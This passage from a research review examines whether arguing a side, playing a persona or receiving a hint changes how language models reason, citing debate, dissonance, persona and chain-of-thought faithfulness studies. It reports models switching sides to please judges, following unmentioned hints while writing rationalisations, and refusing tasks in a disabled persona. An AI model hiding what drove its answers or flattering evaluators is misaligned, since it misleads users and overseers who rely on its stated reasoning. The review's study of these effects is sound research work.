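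The benchmark used only single requests, so it did not measure effects on the model's next answer. Its finding about the debate coach suggests comparing a model that has presented a fallacy as an example of bad reasoning with one that has used it as a real argument. The first may be less likely to use the fallacy afterwards.

### Choosing which side to defend

In most experiments on advocacy, the researcher picks the side, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let the models choose. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across paraphrases. Before a debate, they asked a model which position it preferred to defend and described a judge who was likely to disagree with its earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might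 face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes.

The models often switched to the position the judge would like, but rarely did so when there was no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had to persuade the judge without an opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often before a debate.

Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the model's beliefs may not have changed. The model had to choose a position to defend before a judge, and a debater trying to win would reasonably choose the easier one. Asking the original question again afterwards, with no judge, would show whether the model's own answer had changed. The choice is also very weak evidence about epistemic style, because a model can switch sides and still argue fairly for the new one.

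Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the actual debates, with instructions to be objective rather than play the character. Models won more often when they defended positions they had originally held. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But on a given question, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of debates, whichever model argued for it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' original opinions, the debaters would have won more often when defending them, even without arguing any better.

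GPT-5-chat then compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's original position and one against it. It tended to rate the arguments against the original position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also more aggressive toward the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who have to work harder and often tell more elaborate stories. A simpler possibility is that the models originally took the obvious positions, and less obvious ones need more examples and rebuttal. Either way, assigning a side changed how the models argued as well as what they concluded, so a study of carry-over should look at models that defended their own view separately from those that opposed it.

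### Confidence that rises during a debate

A model debating an assigned side is asked to argue for it in its speeches, but not when it privately assesses the debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on six policy motions between pairs of models from a pool of ten. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, and explained why.

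| | After the opening | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Different models** | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| **Two copies, with a statement that the odds were even** | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to about 100%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished above 75%. The average in the last row is exactly 50% partly because the models' errors cancel out. GPT-4o-mini began at 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%, although both had just read that their chance was 50%.

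Part of the overconfidence may come from when the models stated their confidence. They spoke simultaneously in each round, so each time a model gave a figure, it had read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. That could explain the high opening figures, but it explains the rise less well, because the difference was still one speech at the end, and by then each model had also read two speeches against its position. Proper updating doesn't move confidence in a predictable direction, so an average rise of ten points is a sign of bias.

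But a model could be confident of winning a debate in favor of a policy it would oppose if asked directly. The score also doesn't show how the model treated its opponent's evidence. A score of 83 could follow a fair comparison in which the model overrated its own speech, or a private note in which it dismissed every study the opponent cited.

Researchers could use the private explanations to distinguish these cases. The explanations are some of the best existing material for studying carry-over, because the models were not asked to advocate in them. If a model privately applied a harsher standard to its opponent's studies than to its own, the advocate's double standard would have spread beyond the speeches, though only within the same debate and topic. Prasad and Nguyen compared the explanations with the stated confidence and sometimes found a mismatch, but they did not score how the explanations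 handled evidence.

People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Experienced debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side, and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

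Because the sides were assigned at random, prior opinions can't explain the difference between debaters. One plausible cause is that people who search for arguments on one side remember more arguments for that side. The problem is more literal for a model, since its whole speech stays in the context. It is also easier to fix, because starting a new conversation removes the speech.

### What GPT-4o thought after writing an essay

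The clearest evidence that arguing a side affects a model's later answers comes from Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision. In the first study, with 50 essays of each type, the ratings moved strongly toward the side the essay had argued.

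The second study used 900 essays. In half of the runs the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to them. The average ratings are in standard deviations, with 0 as the average of all the runs:

| | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Essay for Putin** | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| **Control essay** | −0.10 | 0.01 |
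| **Essay against Putin** | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of political essay was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice of which to write and 2.32 when it had one. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who freely argue against their own view change their attitudes to reduce the resulting discomfort. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, because having a choice should matter only to something with a self. They found that differences in quality between the chosen and assigned essays didn't explain the result.

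They also say that the effects are far larger than those in people. This comparison is misleading, because their measure divides the change in ratings by the variation within each group. In a human experiment that variation includes differences between people, but here it is only the variation between runs of a single model, so a modest change will look very large if the model's answers are otherwise consistent.

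Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and varied who supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position whether the model had written it or the user had included it in a message. This also happened when the researchers put the whole exchange into one block of text, with each part labeled by author. They conclude that the model was responding to its context, and that neither a self nor dissonance is needed to explain the result. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), who ran the original study, answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only a humanlike pattern, not sentience, and offer new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them.

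The hidden-writer model can explain why the apparent choice mattered, which the three reruns don't, because they varied authorship but not choice. Suppose that, when free to choose, an admirer of Putin would write the favourable essay 90% of the time, and a critic would write it 30% of the time because someone said it would be useful. A freely chosen essay then triples the odds that its writer is an admirer. If both would write it when ordered to, an ordered essay leaves the odds unchanged. A language model that predicts how the same writer would rate Putin should therefore give higher ratings after a freely chosen essay than after an ordered one, even if the model has no self to protect.

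This explanation doesn't account for the large shift after the model was ordered to write an essay. The essay's arguments may have persuaded the model, or the model may not fully discount a text it was told to write. The first possibility fits the reruns well, because arguments can persuade whoever wrote them. It also fits the belief shifts that Geng and colleagues found after debates. There is also evidence that a model's own words can make it less likely to change its mind. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, models changed their minds 17.2% of the time when they could see their earlier answer and 33.2% when they couldn't, though they were answering a question rather than writing an assigned essay.

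The human results are also less clear than the comparison with GPT-4o implies. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, reports an experiment in which 4,898 people in 39 laboratories wrote essays. Those who argued against their own view changed their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral essay, but having a choice made no significant difference. Lehr and colleagues call GPT-4o's shift without a choice atypical of people, but that shift resembles the results of this larger human study more than GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice does.

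The instruction to ignore the essay is the most important detail for style transfer. The researchers had stopped asking for advocacy and asked for the model's true view, but its ratings still moved. A requested conclusion can therefore persist after the request ends. The ratings don't measure whether a way of arguing persists too. GPT-4o also gave written answers, but the researchers used them only as another measure of how favourable it was. Someone could check those answers to see whether the model mentioned evidence against its rating, and whether it explained that evidence away.

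### A test of the advocate's habits

None of these experiments measured whether an advocate's handling of evidence carries over to another question, and no published study seems to have done so. An experiment could start with two kinds of essay that use the same studies to argue against the bus lane. One would concede that the best study found faster journeys, and the other would say that the council had paid for that result.

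The experimenter would then announce an unrelated task, as Lehr and colleagues did, and have the model explain why the bakery closed, using four findings from a balanced set of ten. If the model's selection were more one-sided after the second kind of essay than after the first, that would suggest that the advocate's habits had carried over. Comparison with a group that wrote a neutral report would show whether fair advocacy also makes the selection more one-sided. Another group would receive the same essays from the user, to test whether writing a bad argument has more effect than reading one.

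The experiment could also test whether naming a fallacy makes a model less likely to repeat it. The experimenter should write two versions of the essay, identical except that one includes a sentence identifying the attack on the council as an ad hominem argument, and insert one at random into each conversation as the model's own earlier turn. Random assignment avoids the selection problem that comes from sorting replies by what the model happened to write. If only the unlabelled version made the later answer more one-sided, asking a model to label its fallacies would be a simple safeguard for people who use it to practise debating.

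## Playing a character or being given a motive

A request for a speech against a bus lane fixes the conclusion. A prompt can also leave the conclusion open and describe a person, for example by telling the model to answer as a retired engineer who has stopped trusting officials. Or it can supply only a motive, such as a warning that the model will have to justify its opinion later. If either kind of prompt changes how the model weighs the findings on bus lanes, an assigned conclusion can't be the cause. But telling the model to answer as a suspicious person is also, in effect, a request for suspicious answers.

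### Personas and accuracy

Researchers use "persona" to mean a description of a character the model is told to play. Early work mostly measured whether personas changed the number of right answers. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues gave four models 19 personas, defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 sets. In 58% of its errors as a disabled person, it declined to answer, often citing the disability. In the rest, it reasoned wrongly without mentioning any stereotype. With GPT-4-Turbo, 42% of the personas lowered accuracy on at least one set, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5.

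When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability, which contradicted its behavior in the role. The instructions may explain part of this. One of the three wordings told the model that its answers "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The model had to infer those abilities, and it relied on a stereotype. That is a serious fault in a product, but it doesn't show that the model had lost any ability.

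Later results are more mixed. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Personas such as "an expert in math" helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Each extra level of schooling in a persona raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count this as a success because they think a model should play the part it is given, whereas Gupta and colleagues treat lower scores for their personas as bias.

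The effects of irrelevant persona details are harder to explain as acting. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour significantly changed its accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. These figures compare the worst of twelve names or six colours with no persona, which will produce some drops by chance, but a regression on all the irrelevant personas also found a significant average drop. There is no stereotype that people who like green are bad at algebra, so the model can hardly have been acting one out. Studies of personas and epistemic style therefore need an irrelevant persona as a control.

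The effect of a persona also depends on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert personas lowered scores on multiple-choice questions in all four subject areas but improved open-ended answers in five of eight categories. Sounding like an expert may help a model write an essay without helping it recall facts.

### Which evidence a persona cites

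*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to epistemic style by asking models which words they took as evidence. Three models classified 500 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and listed the words behind each judgement. They did this both without a persona and while playing each of 21 personas, such as a 15-year-old or a Muslim. Agreement between the personas was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

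Political personas disagreed most with one another. For Mistral-Medium, agreement among them (alpha) was 0.57 for the classifications but 0.75 for the cited words, so they often classified posts differently while citing much the same words. The two figures may not cover the same posts, because the researchers excluded posts that people had labelled normal when they compared cited words. Yang and colleagues conclude that models strongly resist adapting their reasoning style to a persona. But cited words are a limited measure of reasoning, because a short post offers few words to choose from and two readers can cite the same word for opposite reasons.

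The models' written reasoning did change. On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, Mistral-Medium's reasoning scored 87 when the model played someone with no formal education and 28 when it played someone with higher education. An example from GPT-OSS-120B suggests that such a change can be shallow. Playing a person with no formal education, the model judged a post remarking that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. It first analysed the post in its usual style, labelled it "offensive", and wrote that the persona should have a simple view of the world. It then wrote a monologue that begins "I ain't never been to school much", which can't have produced the verdict because it came afterwards.

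Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, prompted models with personality traits instead of demographic ones. They had GPT-4 write 45 short arguments, some of them fallacious, and asked people how likely each conclusion was, with six options from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". People answered once in a hurry while distracted by a riddle, and once with time to think. The models answered under ten prompts, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality traits. One prompt, for instance, described a nervous, emotionally sensitive person and told the model to respond just like that person.

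On the six-option scale, the mix of answers from the ten personality prompts matched the mix of human answers at least as well as ten answers from a prompt without a personality, and for some models much better. This advantage did not hold with only three options. The title refers to reasoning, but the models gave only the option they chose. People's answers vary a lot, and ten different prompts tend to produce more varied answers than one prompt repeated ten times. Giving each prompt a different favourite colour instead of a personality might therefore have improved the match too. The study compared the whole mix of answers with those of a group of people, so it can't show whether a model given the anxious prompt answers the way anxious people do.

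### A conspiratorial character

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, asked four open models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 126 items from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure a conspiracy mindset. Without a persona, the models averaged 3.8 on items saying that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 on items saying that nothing happens by coincidence, but 2.2 on items about UFOs and aliens.

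Corso and colleagues suggest that training may target explicit beliefs more than the general mindset behind them, which would fit the hypothesis that training on claims doesn't change epistemic style. But a careful person could agree with some of the general items. One is that many important things happen that the public never hears about, and people in an earlier survey agreed with it slightly more than the models did (4.1 and 3.9). Agreement that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities is a better sign of conspiracist reasoning. The models averaged 3.8 on that item and people averaged 2.9.

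The researchers then described 160 people by age, sex, race, wealth and politics, and asked the models to predict how each would answer. Average scores moved toward the neutral 3, so agreement rose wherever a model had disagreed at first. Personas who were older, poorer, non-white or Republican scored higher than their counterparts. Corso and colleagues see the move toward neutral as a possible risk, but a sensible forecaster who knew only a stranger's age and income would also guess near the middle.

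A prompt listing conspiratorial beliefs had a much larger effect. The listed beliefs came from one group of items, such as the hidden truth, and the models then answered items from the same group or another. Average agreement rose above 4.5 in all five conspiratorial groups, while answers to irrelevant control items hardly changed. The models extended a few stated beliefs to others that weren't in the prompt, as a conspiracist might. They were also following instructions, as Corso and colleagues acknowledge.

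One result looks more like the models playing a character than changing how they think. The conspiratorial prompt slightly raised their agreement with items on open-minded thinking, such as willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. People with a conspiracy mindset tend to score lower on these items. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models associated a taste for alternative explanations with open-mindedness. Conspiracists often describe themselves as open-minded, and a model playing one may have copied that description. The study doesn't show whether the models would also have treated evidence that way, because they gave each score before justifying it, and the researchers compared only the words in the justifications. The justifications for older personas often mentioned age, retirement and experience, as a narrator explaining a character might.

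Partisan characters raise the same problem. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a neutral social media user generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Left-wing and right-wing personas made endorsement more polarised, most of all for those messages. A model playing a partisan may be less critical of loaded language from its character's side. But loaded language also makes it easier to tell which side a message is on, so a model whose standards hadn't changed could use it to predict what the character would endorse.

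### Playing someone or watching them

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found that making a model defend a character's opinion tended to make it easier to persuade rather than more stubborn. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changed their view. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models judged every reply twice, once in the first person and once in the third. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person version, it predicted as an observer whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

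All eight models were more resistant as observers, and the shift could be large. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 79.6% of replies in the first person and 20.4% as an observer. These rates can be calculated from its errors, since half of all the replies had succeeded. In the first person, it rejected successful replies in 8.0% of its judgements and accepted unsuccessful ones in 37.6%, so its acceptance rate was (50 − 8.0) + 37.6. As an observer, it made those errors in 38.2% and 8.6% of its judgements, so the rate was (50 − 38.2) + 8.6. Its total error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%.

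Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy. A model playing the author meets the objection in the user's message, so giving way looks agreeable, while an observer is under no such pressure. A simpler possible explanation is that the two versions are different tasks. An observer has to predict whether the argument will succeed, and anyone who knows how seldom strangers on the internet change each other's minds will predict failure. A model playing the author has to judge the argument itself, and many of the arguments may have been good.

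The perspective also changed which features of a reply mattered. For most features where models playing the author differed from people, making the models observers brought them closer to people. Appeals to reason lost more of their effect than other appeals when the models became observers, but this comparison is weak because fewer than 3% of the replies made no appeal to reason. Playing the author did not reliably make models open-minded, since GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third of the replies even in that role.

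A character's influence on a model's epistemic style may therefore depend on how the prompt sets up the scene. Researchers who ask a model to be a suspicious man could reach different conclusions about it than researchers who ask it how a suspicious man would react.

### A motive without a character

Pate and colleagues tested motives alone. They repeated four human studies with 73 conditions in total. In one, about a 2007 energy law, some people were warned that they would have to justify their opinion (the accuracy cue), others that they would have to justify their party affiliation (the directional cue), and the rest got no warning. That study also varied which parties backed the law. Another, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, added claims that cast doubt on the science, sometimes with a warning or a correction. The other two varied how divided the parties were. The one on oil drilling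 and immigration also varied the strength of the arguments, and the one on taxes and education also varied how much the issue would affect the reader.

Each model was to answer at least 44 times in every condition. The researchers then compared its average ratings with people's by Kendall's tau, which measures whether two sets of results put the conditions in the same order. Without ties, it is:

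τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose people support a law most in condition A, then B, then C, while a model's order is A, C, B. The two orders match on two of the three pairs of conditions and differ on one, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A score of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship.

| | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and immigration | Taxes and education |
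|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | −0.03 | missing | missing | −0.02 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | missing | missing | missing | 0.13 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | missing | missing | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| **Mistral 8x7B** | 0.42 | missing | missing | missing |
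| **Mistral Small 4** | 0.30 | missing | missing | 0.22 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.25 | 0.28 | missing | missing |

Only three of these correlations are both positive and statistically significant (0.53, 0.42 and Qwen2.5-7B's 0.31 for drilling and immigration), and none is strong. Even with a correlation of 0.53, GPT-4o mini put only about 76% of the pairs in the human order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

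Eighteen of the 40 cells are missing because Pate and colleagues excluded a model from a study if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any one condition. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku withheld answers only under the directional cue, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so mostly without a cue. The motive therefore affected whether some models answered at all, which the correlations can't show.

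A further test makes it unlikely that the missing results would have shown a human-like pattern. When the researchers asked five of the models to give their reasons before the ratings, the models answered more often and 17 of 20 cells had results. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.38.

This is good evidence that bare cues don't make models' opinions follow the human pattern, but weaker evidence that the cues had no effect. Tau reflects all the differences between conditions, including the arguments and party endorsements, so a model could respond to a motive and still rank the conditions differently from people. Some human averages also come from fewer than 50 people, and a second human sample wouldn't have matched the first perfectly.

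Giving reasons did bring the models' opinions closer to their own ratings of the arguments. In the study of drilling and immigration, the correlation between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, the same as for people. For taxes and education it rose from 0.39 to 0.65, still well below the human correlation of 0.90. This effect concerns how a model uses arguments, so it is closer to epistemic style than the main result is. But nobody analysed the reasons, which might have contained double standards that the ratings didn't reveal.

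Pate and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier studies in which models with an assigned role did show something like motivated reasoning, including Cho and colleagues' study of legal summaries. The results are compatible if a cue has this effect only when the model has been given a character. People who expect to justify their party affiliation already have a party, but a model without a persona may have no such loyalty to defend. Under the hidden-writer model, a description of a loyal partisan makes a one-sided writer much more likely, while a request to justify an opinion is weaker evidence of one because it could be addressed to anyone.

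One result counts against this. For the fracking and nanotubes study, Pate and colleagues also gave models the participants' range of ages, incomes, parties and ideologies, and every correlation stayed below 0.24. But that study's cues attacked the science instead of appealing to party loyalty, so it was a poor test of the effect of a partisan character. Repeating the energy study with partisan personas would be a fairer test.

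### Telling portrayal from changed reasoning

Even if partisan personas reproduced the human pattern, the models might only be portraying what they expect of partisans. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model's internal assessment of what is true changes along with its words when it plays a character. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, played 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible ether carries light. They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones.

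With only a prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test, but its internal assessment of truth changed little. The change was selective, with falsehoods the character would have believed scoring higher than those it would have rejected. Training could change the assessment more. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. In models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

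Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a false belief into the model's side of the conversation, then objected that many experts disagree. The fine-tuned model defended the belief 14% of the time, and the more thoroughly trained one 62% of the time. A model that backs down may have been playing a role, but it may also be deferring to the user. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds in context instead of whether the model treats it as true.

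The same approach could work for evidence. An experimenter would have the model play a suspicious character and a careful one, neither with any opinion about bus lanes, and a third whose only trait is a favourite colour. Each would explain what ten mixed findings show about a bus lane. As each character responds, a probe trained to separate strong studies from weak ones would score the findings. If the suspicious character calls the best trial worthless but the probe still rates it as strong, the model is probably only portraying suspicion. If the probe's rating falls too, the role has probably changed how the model assesses evidence.

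Behaviour can also help separate the two. One task could use the made-up creatures from *DERELAB*, where there is no official to distrust and no obvious way for a suspicious person to answer. If the suspicious persona ignored more defeating facts there than the other two personas did, acting would be a poor explanation. The experimenter would then tell the model that the role is over and ask why the bakery closed. A model that had only been acting should weigh the owner's published accounts as it would in a fresh conversation. If it dismissed them as a cover story only after playing the suspicious character, the style would have persisted after the role ended.

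## Reasoning toward an answer the context suggests

A model that explains away contrary findings may have copied the habit from something it read, or it may be arguing for a conclusion that the context or its training already favoured. Suppose a user mentions that a transport professor thinks a new bus lane lengthened journeys, and the model then finds fault with every study that found shorter ones. The user passed on the professor's opinion without any reasoning, so there was no double standard for the model to copy. That opinion induced the motivated reasoning, but the reply could be identical to one from a model that had copied the habit from a one-sided article.

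### The hint experiment

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the standard test for whether models reason toward an answer the context suggests in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. In some prompts the user suggested that answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". The models chose the wrong answers more often when the cues were present, and their chains of thought contained arguments for those answers but no mention of the cues.

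*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine kinds of bias. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. When the prompt included a cue toward B, it instead argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall.

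Either argument looks reasonable on its own. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, were biased but coherent, meaning the argument was logically valid and supported the answer. A judge checking such a reply for self-sealing sentences would probably find none. The bias shows only when someone compares the reply with the model's answer to the same question without the cue.

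### What reasoning models mention

Later work has focused on reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models questions with cues pointing to a wrong answer. One prompt asked which culture built temple mounds and added that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong one. When the professor's opinion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model from the same company. It acknowledged the influence of a long argument 34% of the time, and that of a wrong answer inserted as its own earlier reply 6% of the time.

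Some of these omissions may be accurate. Models changed 1% to 5% of their answers even without a cue and typically 10% to 30% with one, so a few of the switches probably had nothing to do with the professor.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Depending on the model, they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, although Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) had found 39% for the same model with less explicit hints. The rate also depends heavily on the scoring method. For hints from a professor, a model judge counted 53.9% of the chains of thought as acknowledging the influence, while a method that started with keyword matching counted 97.3%. A chain of thought is much more likely to mention the professor than to say that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

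The models also mentioned hints far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers (about 87.5% versus 28.6%, by a keyword count). Young suggests that the models suppress these mentions in their final answers, but a short answer also has less room for them.

A model can acknowledge a hint and still reason carelessly. Chua and Evans quote one chain of thought in which a Gemini model proposes to "work backward from the professor's answer", which is openly motivated reasoning. In another, a Qwen model concludes that it should probably go with the professor's choice, openly deferring without building a case for the answer. Rates of acknowledgement therefore don't measure how often models engage in motivated reasoning.

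Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the omitted hints had worked at least partly through the written reasoning.

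They also sampled many replies to each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 replies by Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was almost 90%. But a user normally sees one reply, and a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its replies to each question would do about as well, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. Sampling more replies made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares.

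### Contradictory answers without a hint

Models can also defend a favoured answer when nobody has added a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 instruction-tuned models and a base model pairs of questions that can't have the same answer. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river.

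Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that the river is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, though the facts didn't support that answer. In one of these runs, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other, a standard it hadn't applied to the first question.

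*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that defends a predetermined answer from reasoning that breaks down. To exclude random errors, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as a failure only if the model did much worse on one question than the other and the error matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that kind of comparison. GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs.

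The researchers acknowledge that a change in wording may make a model recall different facts, which could produce contradictory answers without any favoured conclusion. Even so, the result suggests that some models apply double standards when the context contains nothing to copy.

### When the hint takes effect

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested where in a chain of thought an unmentioned hint influences the reasoning. They chose 40 questions on which a hint made a small DeepSeek model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, gave the model the part before the cut with the same question but no hint, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times.

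The more of the hinted reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. But a chain of reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar gradual increase, because later sentences reveal more about the argument's conclusion.

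The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains of thought written with a hint. Willingness to reconsider, which is part of epistemic style, apparently fell even though the hint displayed no style. So if a model reconsiders less after reading a motivated article, the cause could be the article's conclusion rather than its style.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared a bare assertion of a wrong answer with fabricated evidence for the same answer, adding a single sentence of either kind to 8,627 medical questions. The table gives the share of responses that matched the suggested wrong answer.

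| | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-14B** | 63% | 73% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 43% | 62% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 21% | 49% |

The assertion affected all three models more, although it gave them no material for an argument. The source also mattered, and GPT-5.4 mostly ignored assertions attributed to the patient.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also repeated the cutting experiment on 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had followed the cue without mentioning it, 20 with fabricated evidence and 20 with an assertion. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the chain with fabricated evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through with an assertion. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a model can use a fabricated finding as a premise from the start. A model that believes such a finding may reason correctly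 from it to the wrong answer, which would be only a belief shift.

An earlier test, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), kept the prompt the same and asked for the answer after each sentence of the reasoning. If the answer stops changing early, the rest of the reasoning came after the conclusion. That doesn't make it motivated, since someone who already knows that 17 is prime can still write out an honest proof. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models give the same answer with and without a chain of thought mostly on questions where their beliefs are strong.

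### Probes for motivated reasoning

A model's activations may reveal a hint's influence even when the text of its chain of thought does not. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it answered MMLU questions. The probes could predict from activations early in the chain of thought whether the model would follow a hint. They could also identify the hinted option from activations at the end, and determine whether an answer that matched the hint had depended on it.

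Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used the same approach on three other models and published detailed results. They labelled each reply by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without a hint. If the hint points to B, the labels are:

| | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated** | A | B |
| **Resistant** | A | A |
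| **Aligned** | B | B |

Probes could distinguish motivated cases from the other two kinds before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random motivated case higher than a random case of another kind, so guessing would give 0.5. At the end of the chain of thought, probes separated motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain.

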